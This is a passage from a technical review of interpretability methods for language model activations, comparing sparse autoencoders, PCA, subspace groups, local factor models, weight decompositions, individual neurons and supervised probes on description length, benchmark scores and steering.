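Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to charge for that information. Suppose you want to send someone a model's activations, and the receiver already has the decoder. For each token, you send the list of active latents and their strengths. The description length is the number of bits this takes, and the best autoencoder is the one with the shortest description among those that meet a set error tolerance. An approximate upper limit is

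L0 · (B + log₂ D),

where B is the number of bits per coefficient and D the number of latents. Each extra active latent adds a coefficient and an address, and a larger dictionary makes every address longer.

They apply this to a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000, which needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per coefficient. Sending all 768 raw coordinates needs 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, they consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text and calculate that it would need 13,993 bits. They multiply the 7 bits by the address length, but the formula adds them, so this lookup table would need only about 2,006 bits, less than half as many as the raw coordinates. The autoencoder still needs the fewest bits of the three, though it loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose none.

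Using latents for combinations such as "red square" can lower L0 without shortening the description. Suppose "red" and "square" each occur on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary with one latent for each has an average L0 of 0.2. A dictionary with separate latents for "red only", "square only" and "red square" has an average L0 of 0.19. But if we code each latent's on-off state separately, the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. The split shortens the description only when the features occur together often enough. If half of red inputs were square and half of square inputs were red, the second dictionary would need 0.859 bits, while the first would still need 0.938.

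Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had latents that looked like small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between them in sparsity, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This result comes from only one simple dataset and a judgement by eye.

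### PCA and a sparse dictionary at the same price

Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoder uses 64 of its 3,072 latents on each token. There are about 2⁴⁴⁵ ways to choose 64 items from 3,072, so specifying the active latents takes about 445 bits. (The formula above gives 741 because it also encodes the order of the list, which doesn't matter.) The coefficients take another 512 bits at 8 bits each, for a total of about 957.

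Fixed PCA always uses the same components, so it needs no bits to identify them, and 957 bits can encode about 120 coefficients instead of 64. Adaptive PCA does need bits to identify its components, but it chooses from only 768, so 957 bits are enough for about 75. Delisle and Tan measured both versions only at 64 components, so the table gives limits for the larger numbers of components, calculated in the same way as the earlier limits.

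| Code for one GPT-2 activation | Bits | Variance unexplained outside the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA, 64 components | 512 | 54% |
| Adaptive PCA, 64 components | 825 | 36% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 64 latents | 957 | 14% |
| Fixed PCA, about 120 components | 957 | between 15% and 50% |
| Adaptive PCA, about 75 components | 957 | between 25% and 36% |

The autoencoder still reconstructs more than PCA when both use the same number of bits, even though this comparison doesn't count the bits for PCA's first component. Its lead over fixed PCA could be very small, however, and depends on the precision of the coefficients. At 5 bits per coefficient, the sparse code takes 765 bits, enough for 153 principal components, and the limits no longer show which method reconstructs more.

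Giving every coefficient the same number of bits also wastes bits in PCA. A component whose scores are ten times smaller needs about 3.3 fewer bits for the same absolute accuracy. If activations followed a multidimensional bell curve, essentially no code could beat PCA with bits allocated according to the spread of each component's scores. A sparse dictionary can do better only because real activations are distributed differently. The sparse code could also save bits by giving common latents shorter labels than rare ones. The figure of 120 components is therefore only a rough equivalent of the sparse code.

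### What the bit count ignores

The receiver also needs the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, the autoencoder's 3,072 directions take 18.9 million bits and 120 principal components take 0.7 million. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out because the dictionary is sent only once. Even the larger dictionary adds less than 4 bits per token when spread over the five million tokens that Delisle and Tan trained on.

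For a human reader, the dictionary takes the most work, because somebody has to describe 3,072 latents instead of 120 PCA components. Description length barely reflects this work. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, going from one million to 16 million latents adds 4 bits per active latent, or 128 bits per token. Doubling the number of active latents instead would add about 700 bits and reduce the error slightly less, to 31%. A researcher minimising bits would therefore choose the larger dictionary and have 15 million more latents to describe.

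A low bit count also doesn't mean that anyone can understand the components. The most compact way to send GPT-2's activations is to send the text, at under 16 bits per token, and let the receiver run the model. This reproduces every activation exactly without explaining anything about what the model computed. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring "independent additivity", which means that a person can understand each component separately and then add the explanations together. PCA and sparse autoencoders both build activations by adding components, but that doesn't guarantee that a person can understand each one.

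### Rebuilding activations from their descriptions

Gao and colleagues tried a measurement that requires both coverage and legibility. They wrote an explanation of each latent, used only the explanations to predict which latents were active and how strongly, and passed the predictions through the decoder. They then put the reconstructed activation into the model and measured the model's loss. The reconstruction includes little from latents that nobody can explain or from anything the dictionary misses.

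The explanations were short token patterns with wildcards, because having a language model predict every latent's activation on every token would have taken too much compute. Activations rebuilt from these patterns still accounted for more of GPT-2's predictions than pairs of adjacent tokens could. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better. The patterns can't express abstract concepts, so the results probably understate what good written descriptions could achieve.

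The arithmetic shows how demanding this test is. Let a be a latent's activation and s the prediction. The best rescaling of s multiplies it by E[sa]/E[s²], and the share of a's squared size that remains unexplained is 1 − ρ², where

ρ² = E[sa]² / (E[s²] E[a²]).

When a component (such as a principal component) and its predictions both have mean zero, ρ is the ordinary correlation between them. A description whose predictions correlate with the component at 0.55 then recovers only about 30% of the component's variance.

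For PCA, the total has a simple form because the components are perpendicular. If λₖ is the variance along component k and ρₖ the correlation between its scores and the predictions from its description, the share of variance that the descriptions recover is

Σ λₖ ρₖ² / Σ λₖ.

If every component's description had a correlation of 0.36, as in the earlier bell-curve example, the descriptions would recover 13% of the variance. Describing both ends of each component equally well would raise this to 26%. Full PCA reconstructs all of the variance, but a reader who knew only what the extremes meant would lose most of that coverage.

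Predicting activation strengths also avoids a problem with yes-or-no tests. In one of Gao and colleagues' dictionaries, 512 of 2,048 latents were active on each token, and the latents seemed easy to explain because many were active so often that "active" was nearly always the right prediction. Principal components would also pass such a test, because they are almost never exactly zero.

### Does a better curve improve anything else?

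Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out which measurements capture coverage and legibility together. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Pythia-160M. They gave each autoencoder eight scores.

| Score | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict well with the reconstruction in place? |
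| Automated interpretability | Can a language model predict a latent's activity from its description? |
| Sparse probing | Can a probe recognise a labelled concept from very few latents? |
| Feature absorption | Does a general latent fail on inputs that a more specific latent covers? |
| RAVEL | Can a change to the latents alter one fact about a city or person and leave the others alone? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing latents remove hazardous biology knowledge and little else? |
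| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does deleting the latents for gender stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting the latents for one class harm only that class's probe? |

Dictionaries with a better curve did not reliably do better on the other scores. The clearest example is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. With fewer than 100 active latents, this design ranked fifth of seven on the curve. But in the usual range of L0, the largest Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B did best on five of the eight scores: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

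Absorption shows why coverage and legibility can conflict. All tokens of the word "short" begin with S, so a dictionary with latents for "starts with S" and "short" would activate both on that word. If the "short" latent also represents the initial S, the dictionary needs one fewer active latent. This improves the curve, but the "starts with S" latent no longer activates on "short", so a reader who trusts its label will sometimes be wrong. Nested training counteracts this by making the general latents useful without the specific ones.

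Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but it worsened absorption and, for most designs, SCR. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at an L0 of over 400 active latents, far above the values that favour interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and decline to combine the scores into one, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

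Delisle and Tan trained probes on the 20 most informative latents for four text-classification tasks. Their bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, even in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it had improved reconstruction most.

### Can we trust the benchmark?

A score that disagrees with the curve might capture something the curve misses, or it might be a bad score. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, examined this question in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The paper uses three tests to audit five SAEBench scores and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing.

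One test scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Automated interpretability averaged 0.839 and varied little, so a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be meaningful. TPP with 50 deleted latents averaged 0.094, and two runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

In another test, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and checked whether dictionaries that matched the true directions more closely got higher scores. On sparse probing they mostly did, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts involving features the dictionaries had room to learn. TPP with ten deleted latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten deleted latents but −0.64 with 500, where better dictionaries tended to get worse scores. Even with ten, a perfect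 dictionary built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The remaining test followed autoencoders through training. With 500 latents deleted, both SCR and TPP fell during training, which would mean that training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants, three times each, and compared them on 34 measurements. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL.

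Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP and that sae-probes is the most reliable of the audited scores. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the original sparse probing, and tunes its probes more carefully. Automated interpretability and RAVEL remain partly unchecked because both need real language, which the artificial activations lack.

The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, since two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. Chanin didn't audit the absorption score, so that result still shows that a better curve can come with less trustworthy latents. The audit also helps explain why researchers keep using the curve. Reconstruction error doesn't measure legibility, but no other score distinguished autoencoders nearly as consistently.

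### Do more legible dictionaries steer better?

If legibility makes a dictionary more useful, dictionaries with higher interpretability scores should be better for steering a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 autoencoders across three models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They used SAEBench's interpretability score. To steer a model, they added a latent's direction to the activations while the model wrote, and a language model judged whether the text expressed the latent's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

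The two rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair, was 0.298. The more interpretable of two autoencoders was therefore also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with τ = 0.54 at about 50 active latents, and disappeared at 520 and above. When Wang and colleagues compared designs at matched sparsity, τ averaged 0.17, and the margin of error included zero. Some of the overall agreement may therefore come from sparsity affecting both scores.

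Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score in each model, for instance from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B. Interpretability didn't predict the percentage improvement from selection (τ = −0.07). They report this as the correlation with interpretability vanishing, but they calculated it from the improvement rather than from the steering scores after selection, and an autoencoder that already steers well has less room to improve. Interpretability could therefore still matter among the selected latents.

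The study also compares averages for whole dictionaries, so it can't show whether a legible latent steers better than an obscure one in the same dictionary. Still, we would expect a weak link between legibility and steering if the usual score tests only what causes a latent to activate, because steering depends on the latent's effects.

### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison of PCA and sparse autoencoders would use the same model, layer, tokens and budget for both methods. Since no single budget is neutral, it should report the number of active components, the dictionary size and the bits per token, and cover several budgets. SAEBench includes PCA but keeps all 2,304 components for Gemma-2-2B, so PCA has no reconstruction error and at least ten times as many active components as a typical autoencoder. This can show that the autoencoder's latents are more interpretable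 than PCA's components, but not how the two methods compare at the same budget.

Measuring coverage takes at least two numbers, one for variance and one for behaviour. The variance number should be given both with and without the dominant direction, because one can improve while the other gets worse. When Delisle and Tan rescaled Qwen-2.5-7B's activations to make their variance more equal across directions before training, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its usual value. For behaviour, the replacement loss in nats and the KL divergence are more informative than a percentage of loss recovered.

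Each component's legibility score should be weighted by how much the component contributes to the reconstruction. If a dictionary has 99 latents that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.5 but carries half of the reconstructed variance, the plain average is almost 0.9, while the weighted average is 0.7. Delisle and Tan found in Pythia-1.4B that a dictionary's most important latents can score barely above chance. In PCA, the eigenvalues are the weights. The latents of a sparse dictionary overlap, so their contributions don't add up, and it is safer to rebuild the activations from the descriptions and measure the variance recovered and the replacement loss. Nobody seems to have published this comparison of PCA and sparse dictionaries for a language model, with both ends of each principal component described and the same budget for both methods.

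## Can a different unit of analysis give more of both?

Part of the tradeoff comes from using single directions as components. Small groups of directions can cover more of an activation with fewer coefficients than PCA needs. A network's own neurons cover an MLP's output completely, and they now look far more readable than they did in 2023. But these units still make more work for the reader, usually because there are more parts to label or more parts active at once.

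### One concept, many directions

A dictionary that uses one latent at a time needs more and more latents to cover a circular feature accurately, and the problem gets much worse in higher dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound. Suppose a feature of length t varies freely over some region of a d-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary can spend only k latents on it at a time, with k smaller than d. Keeping the error below ε then takes at least

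C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a six-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 5, so halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by 32. With two active latents it multiplies the bound by 4, and with three by 2. With six active latents, six directions reconstruct the feature perfectly.

An L1 penalty encourages splitting even when the dictionary could use enough latents to represent the feature without it. If a feature occupies a plane and the dictionary has two perpendicular latents in that plane, an activation of length 1 halfway between them needs two coefficients of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A third latent pointing in the activation's direction needs a single coefficient of 1. Adding it lowers the penalty without expanding what the dictionary can represent. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for evenly spread activations and a small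 enough penalty, any extra direction in the feature's subspace lowers the average loss. The proof doesn't cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty.

The subspace-aware autoencoder applies sparsity to groups of directions. The encoder computes a short vector for each group, pₖ = Eₖx, and keeps the s groups with the longest vectors. The reconstruction is the sum of Dₖpₖ over those groups, where the columns of Dₖ are the group's directions. Within an active group, the coefficients can take any value, including negative ones. A penalty on the singular values of DₖEₖ shrinks unneeded dimensions in each group. Each group therefore works rather like a small PCA that is active only when its concept is present.

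Dalili and Mahdavi trained one on GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 active groups per token. They compared it with three ordinary designs that had the same number of directions (24,576) and active latents (120). Some of the tests use ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.6–99.7% | 98.7% |
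| Full absorption of first-letter latents | 21.4% at best | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in concept families | 46.4% at best | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at telling family members apart | 68.9% at best | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability | 86.3–88.4% | 83.2% |

The groups do worse than single latents on the usual scores for both coverage and legibility. They lose 1.3% of the recoverable loss, compared with 0.3–0.4%. Their interpretability score is also lower, probably because one description has to fit several related things, such as the days, months, years and seasons that one group responded to. But absorption, which makes a latent's label unreliable, fell by about half or more. When the groups had only two directions each, average absorption in the families rose back to 43.4%, so the size of the subspace seems to matter.

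The test of telling family members apart somewhat favours the groups, because the researchers picked the latents that best detected the family as a whole. A latent that responds to every weekday may be little help in telling Monday from Friday.

The groups also affect what the model writes. In Mistral-7B, removing the activation's component in the months group's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. On prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector within that subspace raised the probability from 6% to 79%. The controls were other groups and random vectors, so these results show that the group carries the concept, but not that it steers better than an ordinary latent.

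### A separate PCA for each region

Groups still have to add up to the whole activation. An alternative is to divide the activation space into regions and describe each activation by its region and its position there. Dalili and Mahdavi fitted 256 local PCAs, with 16 components each, to GPT-2 activations. On held-out activations, the local PCAs captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for one global PCA with 256 components.

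Global PCA has 256 directions and uses all of them on every token. The local version has 256 regions, each with 16 directions and a centre, so it stores 4,096 directions and 256 centres, about 17 times as many vectors. But for any one token it needs only the region's number and 16 coefficients. At 8 bits per coefficient, that is 136 bits instead of 2,048. Its reconstructions can also lie anywhere in the 768-dimensional space if the regions point in enough different directions, while global PCA's reconstructions all lie in one 256-dimensional subspace.

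Local PCA beats global PCA the way a sparse autoencoder does, by choosing a few directions from a large set. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoder explained 86% of the variance outside the first component with 64 of its 3,072 latents. Local PCA seems to come close to that figure with a quarter as many coefficients, although the two studies used different text and may have treated the dominant direction differently.

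Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, build a full decomposition on this idea, using a classical statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers. It assumes that each activation comes from one of K regions:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten local directions, and z holds the activation's coordinates along them. The coordinates follow a standard bell curve, and the noise is independent in each dimension of x. Each region is therefore a stretched cloud with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the noise variance. Training adjusts the clouds to make a large sample of activations as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new activation belongs to region k:

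p(k | x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ),

where πₖ is how common the region is and N is the bell-curve density. K-means clustering would assign the activation to the nearest centre. The factor model also takes the shape of each cloud into account, so an activation can lie far from a centre and still belong to the region if it lies along one of the region's usual directions of variation.

Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each, from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covers film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", and the region's local directions separate fantasy and adventure from television series and from spy stories. Another region covers the word "National", and its local directions distinguish sports leagues from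 historic registers and government bodies.

### Are the regions easier to read?

Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations into parts with each method and measured the share of the parts' total length that was interpretable. This share was 0.96 for the regions and 0.29 for public sparse autoencoders.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because the two methods were tested differently. For an autoencoder, a language model judged whether the published description of each active latent related to the text. A region had only two parts to judge, the centre and the local offset. Students judged the offset by checking whether the activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that distant points lacked. A cluster of similar examples is useful, but it isn't a description that would let someone predict a new activation's coordinates. The measure also ignores whatever the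 decomposition leaves out. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that ten local directions reconstruct less than a sparse autoencoder does, and that rare or unseen regions fit poorly.

They had a good reason to judge the offset as a whole. Rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves the covariance unchanged, so no single local direction is special, just as no single coordinate of the residual stream is. They still labelled both ends of many local directions separately, and the judges seldom chose "no pattern". The standard scoring of principal components lacks this kind of two-ended description, although the judges only had to say whether the pattern was one of meaning or of form.

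Regions can also split concepts. In 61% of the sampled regions, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme, and "emotions" covers several neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. Mixtures also have difficulty with combinations of concepts. A sparse dictionary can represent a French legal text with one latent for French and one for law, whereas a mixture needs a region for the combination or has to express one of the two through the local directions.

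### Locating and steering with regions

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the regions hold information the model uses. They ran a benchmark that changes the part of an activation thought to hold a fact, such as a city's continent, and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The benchmark also includes a multiple-choice task, in which the target is the position of the correct answer. For sparse autoencoders and regions, a training step with labels selects which components to change.

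| Model and target | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Local factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
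| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% |

The local model did best of the three on seven of the eight targets. Part of its lead over the autoencoders may come from the data, since Shafran and colleagues trained it on examples from the benchmark but used general-purpose public autoencoders. A supervised method that searches directly for the right subspace beat the local model on six targets.

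Facts about places depended on which cluster an activation belonged to, while the answer's position depended on the local directions within the cluster. When the researchers allowed changes only to the cluster centres, Gemma's scores on continent, language and country hardly moved, but its score on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. A method that recorded only an activation's cluster would have missed the role of the local directions.

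For steering, they moved the activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ.

A language model rated how well the resulting text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Moving towards a centre had a median score about twice that of autoencoder latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, though one of the two Llama layers was an exception. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher than both methods. Moving towards a centre overwrites some of what the activation already contained. The test prompt, "I think that", has hardly any content to lose, so the scores don't show how much damage this would do in the middle of a long document.

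### Decomposing the weights

Regions and groups still describe only the activations, and two networks can have the same activations at a layer and use them differently. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead, since the weights determine how the network uses its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

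W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activation along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The subcomponents and the remainder Δ sum exactly to the original matrix. A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the method looks for one that requires only a few subcomponents for any given token.

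A second neural network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between that estimate and 1, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A subcomponent rated 1 therefore stays intact, while one rated 0 may be weakened or removed. The remainder is always rated 0. Further penalties keep the estimates low and discourage subcomponents that many tokens need.

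Predictions about which subcomponents are unnecessary must hold for every permitted combination of removals. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all unnecessary parts together could wrongly classify both as unnecessary, although removing either one alone would change the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training samples some at random and uses gradients to search for the most harmful ones.

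Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 working subcomponents, and processing an average token requires 205 of them across the whole model. One subcomponent in a query matrix and another in a key matrix (the matrices that determine where attention goes) together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Transcoder graphs usually take the attention patterns as given, so they leave this part of the computation unexplained.

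To compare the method with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the rise in next-token loss. They tested both transcoders that each imitate one MLP and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. It isn't obvious how to count active parts fairly, so they used three definitions of sparsity.

| Definition | What it counts |
|---|---|
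| Active parts per module | Latents per transcoder, or subcomponents per weight matrix |
| Active parts per MLP output | Everything used to rebuild one MLP's output, including latents from earlier layers and subcomponents of both MLP matrices |
| Active parameters | All the numbers that make up the active parts |

The definitions matter because the parts differ in size. In this model, a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers (768 + 3,072), as does a cross-layer latent in the first layer that writes to all four. An ordinary transcoder latent has 1,536. Under all three definitions, the weight decomposition gave a smaller rise in loss for the same sparsity.

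Much of this advantage seems to come from the training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their subcomponents to preserve the model's output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they gave both methods the same objectives, the weight decomposition no longer consistently outperformed the transcoders. It was still more robust when they evaluated it on an objective it was not trained for.

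The subcomponents also take more work to interpret. A transcoder's latents add up to its output, but a subcomponent of an MLP's first matrix adds to the inputs of 3,072 neurons. Its effect depends on what the other active subcomponents add to the same neurons.

Coverage of the computation is also incomplete, even though the pieces add up to the weights exactly. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Weakening the unnecessary subcomponents by random amounts raises it to 2.84, and stricter ways of removing them raise it to between 2.94 and 3.02. By the compute measure, these losses match the original model after 27% to 8% of its training. A short search for harmful removals finds ones that change the predictions moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but a search eight times as long finds removals that raise the divergence to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness would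 be desirable, but the result means that removing certain combinations of parts rated unnecessary can still do a lot of damage.

### The network's own neurons

An MLP already writes its output as a sum of simple parts. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ its fixed output direction, the neurons add

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

to the residual stream. This has the same form as PCA or a sparse dictionary, but it has no reconstruction error and needs no training. It covers only what the MLPs write, and leaves out the attention layers.

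Researchers moved away from neurons as the unit of analysis because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer language model for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

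In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata started that OpenAI project and, with Chris Olah, found the image-model circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads the combination back out, and knows of no other published example.

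The essay explains most mixed neurons by what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings during training from ones it already has. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

In estimates for Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats the two signs of a neuron's activation separately and calls each a "pole". Neurons in many recent models multiply two readings of the residual stream. One acts as a gate, and the other can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output direction or subtract it. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on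 how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as one job. The 2023 studies used different models and tools, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't show how much the neurons have changed.

Some of the older evidence comes from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and finds that the principal components give more complete and more interpretable explanations. Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of another early image model partly to its architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements. We may therefore not learn much about recent networks from the AlexNet result, but it shows that neurons aren't the better unit in every network.

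### What neurons write

The 2023 tests mostly examined what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron outputs. They interpreted each neuron's output direction with the Jacobian lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the input is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection between these inputs is not obvious without looking at the neuron's output, and an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

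In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They measured this with a lens that detects only concepts with single-token names, so it could miss a second concept without one. An output direction also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

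The "John" neuron doesn't contradict the older evidence. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, including responding to a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role, and that a unit can meet one and fail another. The "John" neuron meets the causal criterion but not the input one. "Adds the word John" is therefore only part of a legible description, because a reader couldn't use it to predict when the neuron is active.

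Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test this kind of prediction on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with sparse latents, descriptions that are too broad can still score well against random text. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. This resembles Gao and colleagues' test of rebuilding activations from descriptions, but it covers only one neuron's strong activations at a time. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

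testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies that how readable neurons look depends on the text used to study them. That matters for anyone who hopes to anticipate behaviour on unusual prompts.

### How many neurons must a reader follow?

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They take this as evidence that neurons are already sparse.

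inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Spread over the 62 layers of the largest model, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with the 64 latents of a typical TopK autoencoder. The autoencoder has a reconstruction error and the neurons have a cutoff error, so the two counts aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is very large.

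The 7.8% also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the rule Tigges and colleagues used keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

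Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than earlier work suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. In Marks and colleagues' earlier study of the same behaviour, circuits of neurons were many times larger than circuits of latents. Arora and colleagues chose neurons with a newer gradient-based method, so the difference in size may have come partly from how researchers searched for the neurons.

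## When the target is known, which method detects, locates and changes it best?

When researchers have labelled examples of the property they care about, supervised methods usually do best. A simple probe on the raw activation detects the property better than sparse latents do, and a subspace trained with labels locates it better than PCA or a sparse dictionary. PCA sometimes beats sparse autoencoders at these tasks, but the raw coordinates do at least as well as PCA.

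### What labels change

Suppose a company wants to flag harmful requests and has thousands of labelled examples. It needs only one number per request that is high when the request is harmful, not an explanation of the whole activation. A linear probe computes such a number as w · x + b. The probe reads the full activation x, so there is no reconstruction error, and nobody has to name any components.

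Full PCA makes no difference to such a probe, because

w · x = Σₖ (w · uₖ)(uₖ · x).

Any weights on the raw coordinates therefore have an exact equivalent on the component scores. Rotation also leaves the length of w unchanged, so the usual penalty on squared weights stays the same. Truncated PCA, by contrast, leaves fewer weights to fit, which helps when examples are scarce, but it may drop the property.

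A direction's variance is a poor guide to its usefulness for a probe. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and each group follows a bell curve along two perpendicular directions. Along the first direction, each group has a variance of 1 and the group means are 1 apart. Along the second, the variance is 0.01 and the means are 0.5 apart. The first principal component lies within 6 degrees of the first direction and accounts for 96% of the variance. A probe that uses only this component ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one 77% of the time. This percentage is called the AUC, and guessing gives 50%. The best probe on both directions has an AUC above 99.9%.

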